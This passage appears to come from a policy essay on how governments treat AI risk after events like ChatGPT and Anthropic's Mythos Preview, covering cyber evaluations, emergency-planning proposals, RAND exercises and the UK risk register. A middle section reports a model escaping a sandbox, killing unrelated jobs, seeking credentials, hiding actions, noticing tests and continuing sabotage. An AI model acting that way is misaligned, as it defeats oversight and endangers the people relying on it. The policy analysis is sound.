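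Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, people in companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Authors from both companies and universities wrote the other four. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics are steering the debate and politicians are relatively quiet, though they call the findings preliminary, and politicians still wrote about a fifth of the pieces. They also found that the Swedish pieces put more emphasis on short-term risk from 2022 onwards, even while the pause letter was producing headlines about extinction.

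American local officials became more worried in the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, repeated with the same questions for 504 officials a year later.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
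| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The number of AI bills in Congress also rose, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, an increase of 440 per cent, and 14 of them became law.

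Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences between the two surveys. GPT-4, the pause letter and several competing chatbots all appeared in those twelve months, so nobody can isolate ChatGPT's effect. The officials' concerns were also mostly familiar. Most expected more surveillance (83 per cent) and more misinformation (69 per cent) over the next few decades. The policies that won majorities included data privacy rules, retraining for workers, stronger antitrust law and a requirement that AI systems be safe, robust and fair, none of which is a plan for an AI emergency.

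The same tendency appears in Europe. Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, used automated text analysis and close reading to track how EU policy documents and news articles discussed risk around the arrival of ChatGPT and the AI Act. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education, and risks at scale.

A study of the years before ChatGPT suggests why a popular product would have this effect. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress, and found that the public led Congress on AI's economic side but not on its ethics. If that pattern continued, millions of new users would have led Congress to talk more about AI but not about its dangers. Schiff warns that his data cover a single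 presidency and that his methods give only limited evidence of cause.

### Why 2023 produced institutes and declarations

What ChatGPT revealed partly shaped the form of the response. After Chernobyl exposed a missing rule, diplomats wrote one. ChatGPT mainly showed officials that they did not know what AI systems could do, and the natural remedy was to set up a body to investigate this.

The proposals also differed in how much agreement they needed. A pause required every leading laboratory to agree, and a licensing agency required an act of Congress, where, as Hatz and colleagues point out, a lack of consensus made comprehensive AI legislation unlikely. Ministers could set up a testing institute without a new law, and the companies were willing to cooperate. An institute could in principle study both the present harms that Gebru worried about and the catastrophic ones in the pause letter,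 so nobody had to settle first which mattered more. A non-binding declaration was similarly attractive because the United States and China could both sign it.

The people involved may have mattered as much. Academics, executives and campaigners led the debate, and they proposed research, standards and laws, which are what they know about. Emergency planners had little part in it. In the United States, counties and cities do much of the emergency planning, but 57 per cent of the local officials in the survey thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make one.

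It is reasonable to see the institutes as a first step, with plans to come later, because it is difficult to plan for a danger that nobody has measured. The first official report on a survey for dangerous asteroids came 24 years before the national strategy. But an institute can change its purpose long before any plan appears. In 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* cites as a sign of a shifting policy landscape. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute (AISI) the same year and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute kept testing models, however, and could check Anthropic's claims when the company announced Mythos Preview.

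### What Anthropic announced, and why it restricted access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the company's new model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Over a few weeks, the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without exposing the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a computer.

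Anthropic reasoned that such abilities would soon spread to people with worse intentions, and that defenders should have a head start. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. It would not make Mythos Preview generally available because it first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a less risky model.

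Anthropic loosened the restrictions in stages. On 2 June 2026, it reported more than 10,000 serious flaws found so far and extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October, it opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals, including a newer version of Mythos.

Mythos Preview met the harm criterion for a focusing event more clearly than ChatGPT did. A previously unknown vulnerability in a widely used operating system is a specific danger that engineers can confirm and repair. The announcement also had definable communities of interest, such as banks and software maintainers. It was sudden for the public, though the underlying ability had been improving for years. It was weaker than ChatGPT's release on the criterion that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time, since Anthropic had already discussed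 the model with American officials.

Anthropic's announcement presented a problem, a remedy and a list of partners, which made the company an almost textbook policy entrepreneur. The announcement was also advertising, because calling a product too powerful to sell praises it, and some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, records the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that releasing GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe.

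### The British tests and the letter of 15 April

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave Britain its own evidence, from two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

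Mythos Preview did not finish a simulation of an industrial system, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a later version completed every simulation the institute had. AISI cautioned that the tests could not show whether the model would beat a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model attacked because the testers had "explicitly directed" it to and had given it network access. The tests therefore measured what an attacker could do with Mythos Preview, not whether the model would attack anyone unasked.

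On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that serious attacks had until recently depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that AI models could now do much of that work. They cited the institute's estimate that the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, down from every eight. They described the danger as coming from criminals, who would go where defences were weakest.

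The recommended steps were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". Boards should discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to a serious incident. Firms should obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, and sign up for free warnings from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The head of the NCSC published a letter in the *Financial Times* at the same time, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Natalie Black, of the communications regulator Ofcom, told operators of essential services to follow the NCSC's advice on advanced AI.

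### Bankers and finance ministers

American financial officials reacted fastest. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the private meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

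The news reached other governments just before the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington, where war in the Middle East was the main subject. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) describes officials searching for information about a model that most of them could not examine.

| April 2026 | Who | What they did | The problem as they described it |
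|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned the heads of five large banks | Cyber attacks on banks |
| 12 | Head of the IMF | Said the global monetary system was not prepared | Fast-growing risks from AI |
| 14 | President of the European Central Bank | Gave a television interview | A model "in the wrong hands" |
| 14 | IMF financial counsellor | Urged "extremely proactive" policy | Cyber security, among other AI threats |
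| 15 | UK ministers | Wrote to business leaders | Criminals with AI tools |
| 15 | Finance chiefs of the G7, a group of large advanced economies | Discussed an international framework for governing AI | Risks that no country could handle alone |

The IMF entries come from AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026) and Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026).

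Officials moved much faster in 2026 than in 2023. The first summit on AI safety took place eleven months after ChatGPT's release, while the warning to the banks came within hours of Claude Mythos Preview's release and the British letter within eight days. Agencies that already dealt with cyber attacks had little to invent, since they had contacts, advice and certificates ready.

The American response was fast, but the meeting at the Treasury produced no rules and no written record, as law student Ovais Rehman Shah points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The bankers left without knowing what the warning obliged them to do, and if one of their banks were later attacked, a court would have to reconstruct what its chief executive had heard. Shah proposes that regulators define in advance when they will call such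 a meeting and who must attend, and that they send attendees a written summary.

This modest idea would turn an improvised reaction into a procedure, and contingency plans consist mostly of procedures. Regulators may prefer not to keep a record because it would limit their discretion. Shah answers that the banks' lawyers will now write their own accounts of the meeting, and the regulators will have no chance to correct them.

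### Did officials take up only what they already owned?

These responses suggest that officials focused on cyber attacks by people, which existing agencies already handled, and left aside the possibility that a model might misbehave on its own. Research on American state legislatures gives some reason to expect this. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. AI had no settled definition and no policy field of its own, so advocates could attach it to whichever existing field had the most favourable politics. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping". In April 2026 cybersecurity was an obvious choice, because people already accepted that hackers were a threat.

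Mythos Preview is a useful test because Anthropic published evidence about both dangers. The model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, has a section of autonomy evaluations and a chapter on cyber. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) examined the card for signs of loss of control in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology. One early version escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about it on public websites. A model told to end one job also shut down others. Some versions searched for credentials or tried to conceal their actions. In about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

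Kendall and Jarvis mentioned none of this, and the finance officials' public remarks were about attackers, banks and software. Verma and Tkeshelashvili think this was a mistake, and argue that policymakers should also ask what a capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some freedom and poorly enforced constraints. They add that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during that use. They conclude that tests before release cannot be the main safeguard, and that governments should put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. Their advice on incidents is close to emergency planning, which is unusual among the responses to Mythos.

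Ownership of the issues probably doesn't fully explain the officials' choice. The evidence for the cyber threat was much stronger. Anthropic could point to thousands of flaws, many of them in widely used software, while the evidence of misbehaviour came from a handful of incidents, and nearly all the severe ones involved earlier versions of the model. The company rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". A minister sending only one letter could sensibly choose to write about cyber attacks. The audience also matters, because a bakery or a law firm can do little about a model that sabotages its developer's research.

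Part of the British government did study autonomous behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published on 1 April, before the announcement, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described the institute's method for testing whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they tested. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, describes the improved tests that the institute then ran on early versions of Mythos Preview. One test gives a model opportunities for sabotage without prompting it to take them. The other starts the model partway through an attempt at sabotage and records whether it continues.

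Mythos Preview did not go rogue unprompted, but when it was started partway through a rogue attempt, it continued about twice as often as earlier models and usually hid what it was doing. This second result shows how readily the model continues a bad plan already under way, not how often it would begin one. Still, a government body was measuring the behaviour that the letter to businesses left out.

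The G7 discussion supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The finance chiefs were seeking an international framework for governing AI, which would go well beyond cyber defence and which no agency was responsible for. The Financial Stability Board, which normally coordinates on threats to the financial system, had mostly left cyber risk alone because some members did not want to speak openly in a group that includes China. But the Bloomberg report of the discussion, published in The Star, relies on two unnamed people, one of whom said there was support for exploring the topic but no clear route forward.

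Some of the cyber advice would also help against an AI system acting on its own, which would need passwords, permissions and unpatched machines much as a criminal does. AISI's list of basics, for example, includes access controls and thorough logging. A firm that followed the advice would be harder for a person or an AI system to break into, but it would not know whom to call if the intruder was a model that nobody had directed.

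The reading therefore describes fairly well what officials told businesses and banks, but it overstates what governments did as a whole. Cyber attack already had plans and lead agencies before April 2026. Loss of control gained official test results, but a test of one model in a simulated laboratory does not estimate how likely the danger is or how it would affect the country, so these results alone do not move loss of control to "assessed". Ministers received the hacking results and could respond by writing a letter and recommending an agency, while it is unclear which department would have had to act on an alarming result about sabotage. The risks that the UK government added to its National Risk Register in July 2026 were cyber risks.

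## Reports, exercises and ready-made plans as substitutes for an event

British ministers could respond to Mythos Preview within eight days because the government already had advice on hacking to send out. They had no comparable advice on loss of control. Since 2024, researchers and think tanks have tried to prepare governments for it without waiting for an accident, by writing reports, rehearsing imaginary crises and drafting plans that officials could adopt quickly. AI companies have begun rehearsing too, for their own reasons.

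An exercise has some advantages over a disaster. It hurts nobody, the organisers can repeat it with different people, and they can tell participants what caused the simulated crisis. Reports and exercises fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, though. They can meet one of his five conditions by revealing a possible harm, but a report that takes a year to write is not sudden, and only the participants experience an exercise.

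### Two reports on loss of control

In late 2022 the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small American company, to assess the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including officials and employees of leading AI companies, and published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024. *Defense in Depth* divided the dangers into weaponisation and loss of control, and argued that in the worst case they could lead to human extinction. It recommended that Congress create an agency to license the training of models above a set amount of computing power, and suggested outlawing the publication of the most powerful models' weights.

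Gladstone's less dramatic recommendations included training for officials, an early-warning system and contingency plans for particular scenarios. These would have put AI on the preparedness agenda without a new licensing law, but most of the press coverage was about extinction and licences.

State Department funding made the report newsworthy, but the report had no official standing because a disclaimer stated that it did not represent the department's views. Congress has not created the proposed agency, and the report is hard to connect to any other official action. In Kingdon's terms, the main proposal never became acceptable to the people in power. Schiff suggested the same explanation for why earlier federal documents lacked strict precautionary rules.

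The International AI Safety Report had much broader support. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio led about a hundred experts in writing it, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments. The first full edition, in January 2025, treated loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario. The experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause it but disagreed about how likely it was to happen later.

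The second edition, in February 2026, defined loss of control to include cases where people could still regain control but doing so would be "extremely costly". Gruetzemacher (2026) quotes the definition in full in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* and builds his whole framework on the distinction between these cases and those where control cannot be regained. The distinction is useful to emergency planners. If control cannot be regained, they can only try to prevent the loss, but if it can, they can decide in advance who will regain it and how.

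Official action is harder to find, and it is unclear whether any government has changed an emergency plan because of either edition. The first edition came out shortly before a summit in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, told other governments that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The report comes close to the "assessed" step of the scale, because governments asked for it and it covers loss of control. But independent experts wrote it, and governments that support the project do not thereby adopt its findings. It also does not estimate what loss of control would do to any particular country, as a national risk assessment would have to. On a strict reading, both editions count as discussion.

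### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Day After exercises simulate a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation, spend two hours playing a committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the US president. The designers expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for lawmakers to deal with beforehand. They therefore accept the usual finding about focusing events and try to prepare officials for such an event.

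*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world. The players do not know who is responsible, and they have to decide whom to suspect, whether to use military force to deter a hostile state, and whether to shut down digital systems despite the economic damage. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

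The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI system, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Stone's argument about causal stories applies here, with the added danger that a mistaken story could start a war.

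The players did agree on some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They then ran into gaps in what the government could do:

- They did not know which systems to disconnect, how to do it, or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.
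- They needed people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model within days, and many pointed out that most such people work for private companies.
- They wanted a channel to China for this particular danger, set up before a crisis.
- They had no agreed way to attack a rogue system. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- In two runs they discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

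In one run, players realised that the AI agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. Smith and colleagues report that participants thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to write a response plan, let alone carry one out.

The exercise is good evidence that a capable group, given this problem without warning, finds no plan ready to use. It is weaker evidence of what real officials would do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The other players were analysts, and no one in the third run had served at the most senior level. The organisers also adjusted the scenario between runs.

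The exercise used a severe scenario, a global AI insurgency 12 to 18 months ahead. A year earlier, a different RAND team had found no compelling evidence that AI could take control away from humanity within 30 years. The two do not contradict each other, because an exercise is not a forecast, but a sceptical official could easily dismiss the result by rejecting the premise. Several of the centre's donors have long supported work on catastrophic AI risk, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

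The exercise may differ most from a real incident in its second turn, which gave the players a reliable answer about who was responsible before their two-hour session ended. Real officials might wait months for an answer, and it might come from the company whose system was at fault. An exercise in which the cause never became clear would be a harder test, and probably a more realistic one.

### Who decides, who is told and who acts

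Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, asked whether the American government would notice a loss of control in time and what it would do. In their scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research. Progress accelerates until the staff no longer understand the experiments, and some employees become alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. A junior official who hears from them might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why faster AI research is an emergency.

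Wasil and colleagues proposed that the government staff a hotline with people who could recognise an AI emergency, interview developers' employees regularly and place inspectors inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors. A new office would alert the president's advisers and write emergency plans, which would specify when they take effect and whom to contact at AI companies and computing providers. Wasil and colleagues also noted that AI did not appear in FEMA's National Preparedness Report, and suggested adding it to the national preparedness system as a first step.

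The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies had no common way to recognise a loss of control, which fits the conflicting definitions that Stix and colleagues documented. It also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues gave developers more of the work than Wasil and colleagues did, and asked governments mainly to set criteria, receive reports and protect whistleblowers.

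Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues from earlier crises that governments seldom invent new arrangements in an emergency and more often activate existing ones. It therefore recommends that states negotiate "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm periods, settling their scope, main obligations and wording, and adopt them when a crisis makes that politically possible. Each agreement would have separate parts, so that governments could match it to the crisis, and would rely on existing bodies to enforce it.

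| Proposal | Who decides | Who is told | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | The president and senior security advisers | A hotline, then a new AI emergency office, then the president's advisers | The government halts development, secures the model's weights and convenes experts within 48 hours |
| Somani and colleagues | Governments and developers agree criteria beforehand; developers follow set escalation rules | Governments, possibly under mandatory reporting | Developers contain the system; AI safety institutes and departments coordinate |
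| Chatham House | Governments, using emergency powers that start at agreed triggers and remain open to legal challenge | Governments and allied institutes, through emergency channels | Companies pause or shut down systems; cross-border expert teams help |

The plans assume that companies will usually know about a threat first, and they call for a fixed route for companies to inform governments. They differ on who should contain the system. Somani and colleagues leave most of the containment to the developer, which is sensible while the system is still on the developer's own machines. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the work, because in their scenario the company's leaders have already refused to slow down.

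Halting the work requires legal power over a private company. FEMA has no such power, and Chatham House recommends that each government create it in advance, including the ability to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan covers incident response, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, called the plan a high-level blueprint with open questions about legal authority.

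Authority becomes a much bigger problem once a system has spread. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse, which companies and regulators could install now with little political difficulty. Stopping an adversarial system might require a government to shut down data centres, then networks, and in the worst case electrical power, which would kill many people. No minister could improvise that decision, and few would want to authorise a plan for it. Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful, for example by protecting food and medicine supplies, so that leaders would be more willing to order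 one.

### A solution without a problem or the politics

In Kingdon's framework, nearly all of this work, from hotlines to draft treaties, belongs to the policy stream. A policy window also requires a recognised problem and favourable politics, which a well-written plan does not create. Chatham House acknowledges that whether governments would use a prepared agreement in a crisis still depends on "context and political will in the moment".

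The main precedent for a ready-made plan is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The United States led work on a full draft that was ready years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. The draft sped up agreement once the politics changed, but it did not cause that change. The amendment also extended a treaty that was already working, and AI has no such treaty.

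Exercises come somewhat closer to supplying the problem. Players in Robot Insurgency had to imagine the danger happening to them, with deaths and a president waiting for advice, and that may affect an official more than a table of test scores. But each run involves at most sixteen people, and voters who have never heard of the exercise won't press officials to act. Organisers deliberately keep the exercises private so that players will speak freely, which means they don't meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event at about the same time.

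An unused plan can still be useful. Kingdon described "softening up", a long process in which specialists repeat an idea in papers and meetings until the people who would have to approve it no longer find it strange. An official who has already argued about disconnecting data centres will find the question less outlandish the second time. This effect is real but hard to measure, and people who run exercises have an interest in believing in it.

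Triggers could do more than soften opinion. If a government agreed beforehand that, say, a model copying itself outside its developer's servers would start an emergency procedure, officials would not need a disaster to recognize the problem. NASA's alerts about asteroids that might hit Earth work this way. A trigger converts an indicator into an event, at least for the officials who have to respond to it. Adopting a trigger is still a political decision, though, and governments would first have to settle the argument about definitions that Somani and colleagues found unresolved.

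### Exercises and reports that did change plans

A clear example of an exercise that changed official practice comes from computer security. In June 1997 the US military ran Eligible Receiver, in which hackers from the National Security Agency easily broke into Pentagon networks using only publicly available tools. In February 1998 real intruders broke into military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials at first suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers with help from a young Israeli. At the end of that year the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks.

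The exercise deserves only part of the credit, since the intrusion eight months later showed that the danger was real. But the intrusion did little damage, so an exercise and a near miss together were enough. This was easier than it would be for AI, for two reasons. The Pentagon ran the exercise on its own networks, so the people it embarrassed had the authority to fix the problem. The hackers also broke into real systems, so a sceptical general could not reject the premise the way a sceptical official can reject that of Robot Insurgency.

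Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on American cities, resembles RAND's more closely because outside organisations ran it. In the scenario, the players, with former senator Sam Nunn as president, ran short of vaccine within days. The government had ordered some new vaccine in 2000, but it ordered enough for every American only after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. The attacks made it politically easy to buy the amount of vaccine that the exercise had shown a response would need.

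A government can also run its own exercise and not have time to fix the problems it reveals. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic arriving from China. The draft report described confusion about which agency was in charge. COVID-19 appeared a few months later, before officials had resolved the confusion.

Among reports, the best precedent is the 2014 audit that NASA officials cited as the reason for creating their planetary defence office. NASA's own auditor examined an existing programme, and the agency could carry out the recommendation without a new law. Gladstone and RAND wrote their reports on AI from outside government, with no programme to audit, and much of what they proposed would need Congress to act. An inspector general who asked a single department how it would respond to an AI system that nobody controlled might achieve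 more than another national strategy.

China may be the closest example in AI of planning that succeeded without a focusing event. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) recounts that in September 2024 a group of AI experts, including several prominent Chinese scientists, called on governments to build institutions for AI emergencies. That December, a national standards committee released draft guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services. In February 2025, the new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. The committee issued its final guidelines in September 2025. They set four levels of severity and tell companies what to do before, during and after an incident.

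China's case shows that a government can put AI into an emergency plan without an AI disaster happening first. It is much less clear that the experts' statement led to the plan, because officials may have begun drafting earlier. Loss of control is also less prominent in these documents than the list might suggest. Zhang and colleagues infer from the list that the authorities have catastrophes in mind, but acknowledge that existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. The standards committee names loss of control in a separate, non-binding framework. On the scale, China has partly planned for AI incidents in general, while its treatment of loss of control has not clearly gone beyond discussion.

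### The companies' own rehearsals

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would happen politically after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

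The planners assume Democrats will be stronger after the November midterms and will move quickly to restrict AI. They also expect obstacles, including a Congress that does not understand the technology, an economy that depends on AI investment, and freely downloadable models that no law could recall. Company executives believe regulation cannot pass now but want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI told Curi that it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

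This is what Kingdon would expect of policy entrepreneurs who expect a policy window to open, and the companies have more money, expertise and access than anyone else who might use it. Curi describes efforts to educate members of Congress rather than finished bills, but the objection still applies. If the companies' ideas are the only ones that legislators know when an attack happens, the resulting law may protect the companies, for example by shielding them from lawsuits or imposing costs that only the largest could afford. Fortune (2026) describes a long-standing worry about "industrial capture", in which safety comes to depend on the incentives and rivalries of a few executives working closely with governments.

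The objection has some historical support. Vaccine makers obtained protection from lawsuits while the government was preparing for pandemic influenza. But those companies had not caused the influenza, whereas an AI developer might shape the response to an accident it had caused.

The companies do not all want the same law, which weakens the objection somewhat. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes them flooding Washington with competing blueprints that differ on whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Legislators who hear rival proposals can more easily spot the self-interest in each, although the companies could still agree on limiting their own liability. Planning without the companies is also difficult. The players in RAND's exercise wanted company experts, and all three plans in the table depend on company reports.

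How much companies should help write a ready-made plan probably depends on what the plan covers. They have to help write the part that lists whom to call and how to switch a system off, and they gain little by getting it wrong. They have much more to gain from shaping the rules on who pays, who investigates and what developers may build afterwards, so governments have good reason to get those drafts from someone else. Congress can already debate a bill to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, which Curi reports has support from both parties and some of the industry. Experts have questioned whether anyone could switch off every AI system, and legislators can examine that doubt more carefully before an emergency than in the days after one.

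## The UK National Risk Register and AI loss of control, 2023 to 2026

British officials have a regular procedure for deciding which threats deserve a plan. They assess the most serious dangers to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. When the 2026 edition came out on 14 July, the government had recognised AI as a risk for three years, and an MP had formally asked for loss-of-control scenarios. The edition added several cyber attacks, but there is no sign that it added the risk of an AI system acting by itself.

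### How a risk enters the register

Officials consult scientists, practitioners and other experts about which risks to include, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A lead government department is responsible for each risk, usually the one that deals with the subject day to day. The department prepares a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do, and expert panels with independent chairs review the result.

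The likelihood estimate covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for malicious threats, which can change faster. Scores run from 1, for a chance below 0.2 per cent, to 5, for a chance above 25 per cent. Impact also has five grades, from minor to catastrophic, and depends on the most severe effects across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and international order.

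The method can be used to assess a danger that nobody can describe precisely. One of the highest-rated risks is a pandemic of "disease X", an illness that doesn't exist yet. Officials assume that up to half the population would fall ill, put the likelihood at between 5 and 25 per cent and rate the impact as catastrophic.

When a threat is included in the register, a lead department has to ensure that arrangements exist for planning, response and recovery. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply while other departments dealt with the effects on their own sectors, according to a UK government update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Departments and local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, use the scenarios to write response plans, according to the Royal Academy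 of Engineering's *Building resilience*. A threat in the register has therefore been "assessed" and is usually most of the way to being "planned for".

Including a risk in the register does not guarantee that the plan for it will suit the emergency. Before COVID-19, the government based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. It has since widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

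### AI as a chronic risk

The register deals mainly with acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are long-term challenges, such as climate change, that gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life. The Cabinet Office said in the 2023 edition that it left chronic risks out to make the register easier for emergency planners to use.

AI first appeared in that edition, as a chronic risk. The government described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), and gave harmful misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. He called for an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council.

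In July 2025 the UK government published its first dedicated assessment of long-term risks, the *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 risks under seven themes. It lists "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" under technology and cyber security, near entries on reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

Loss of control fits badly into the division between acute and chronic risks, because dependence on AI builds up slowly but a failure could be sudden. The register does not score chronic risks, so listing AI as one does not oblige any department to describe a worst-case AI emergency or say who would respond to it.

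### Two ministers' answers

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed (Parallel Parliament, 2026), an independent MP, asked in a written question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis replied for the Cabinet Office five days later without saying yes or no. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), he said that the government kept all the risks under review, that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covered it.

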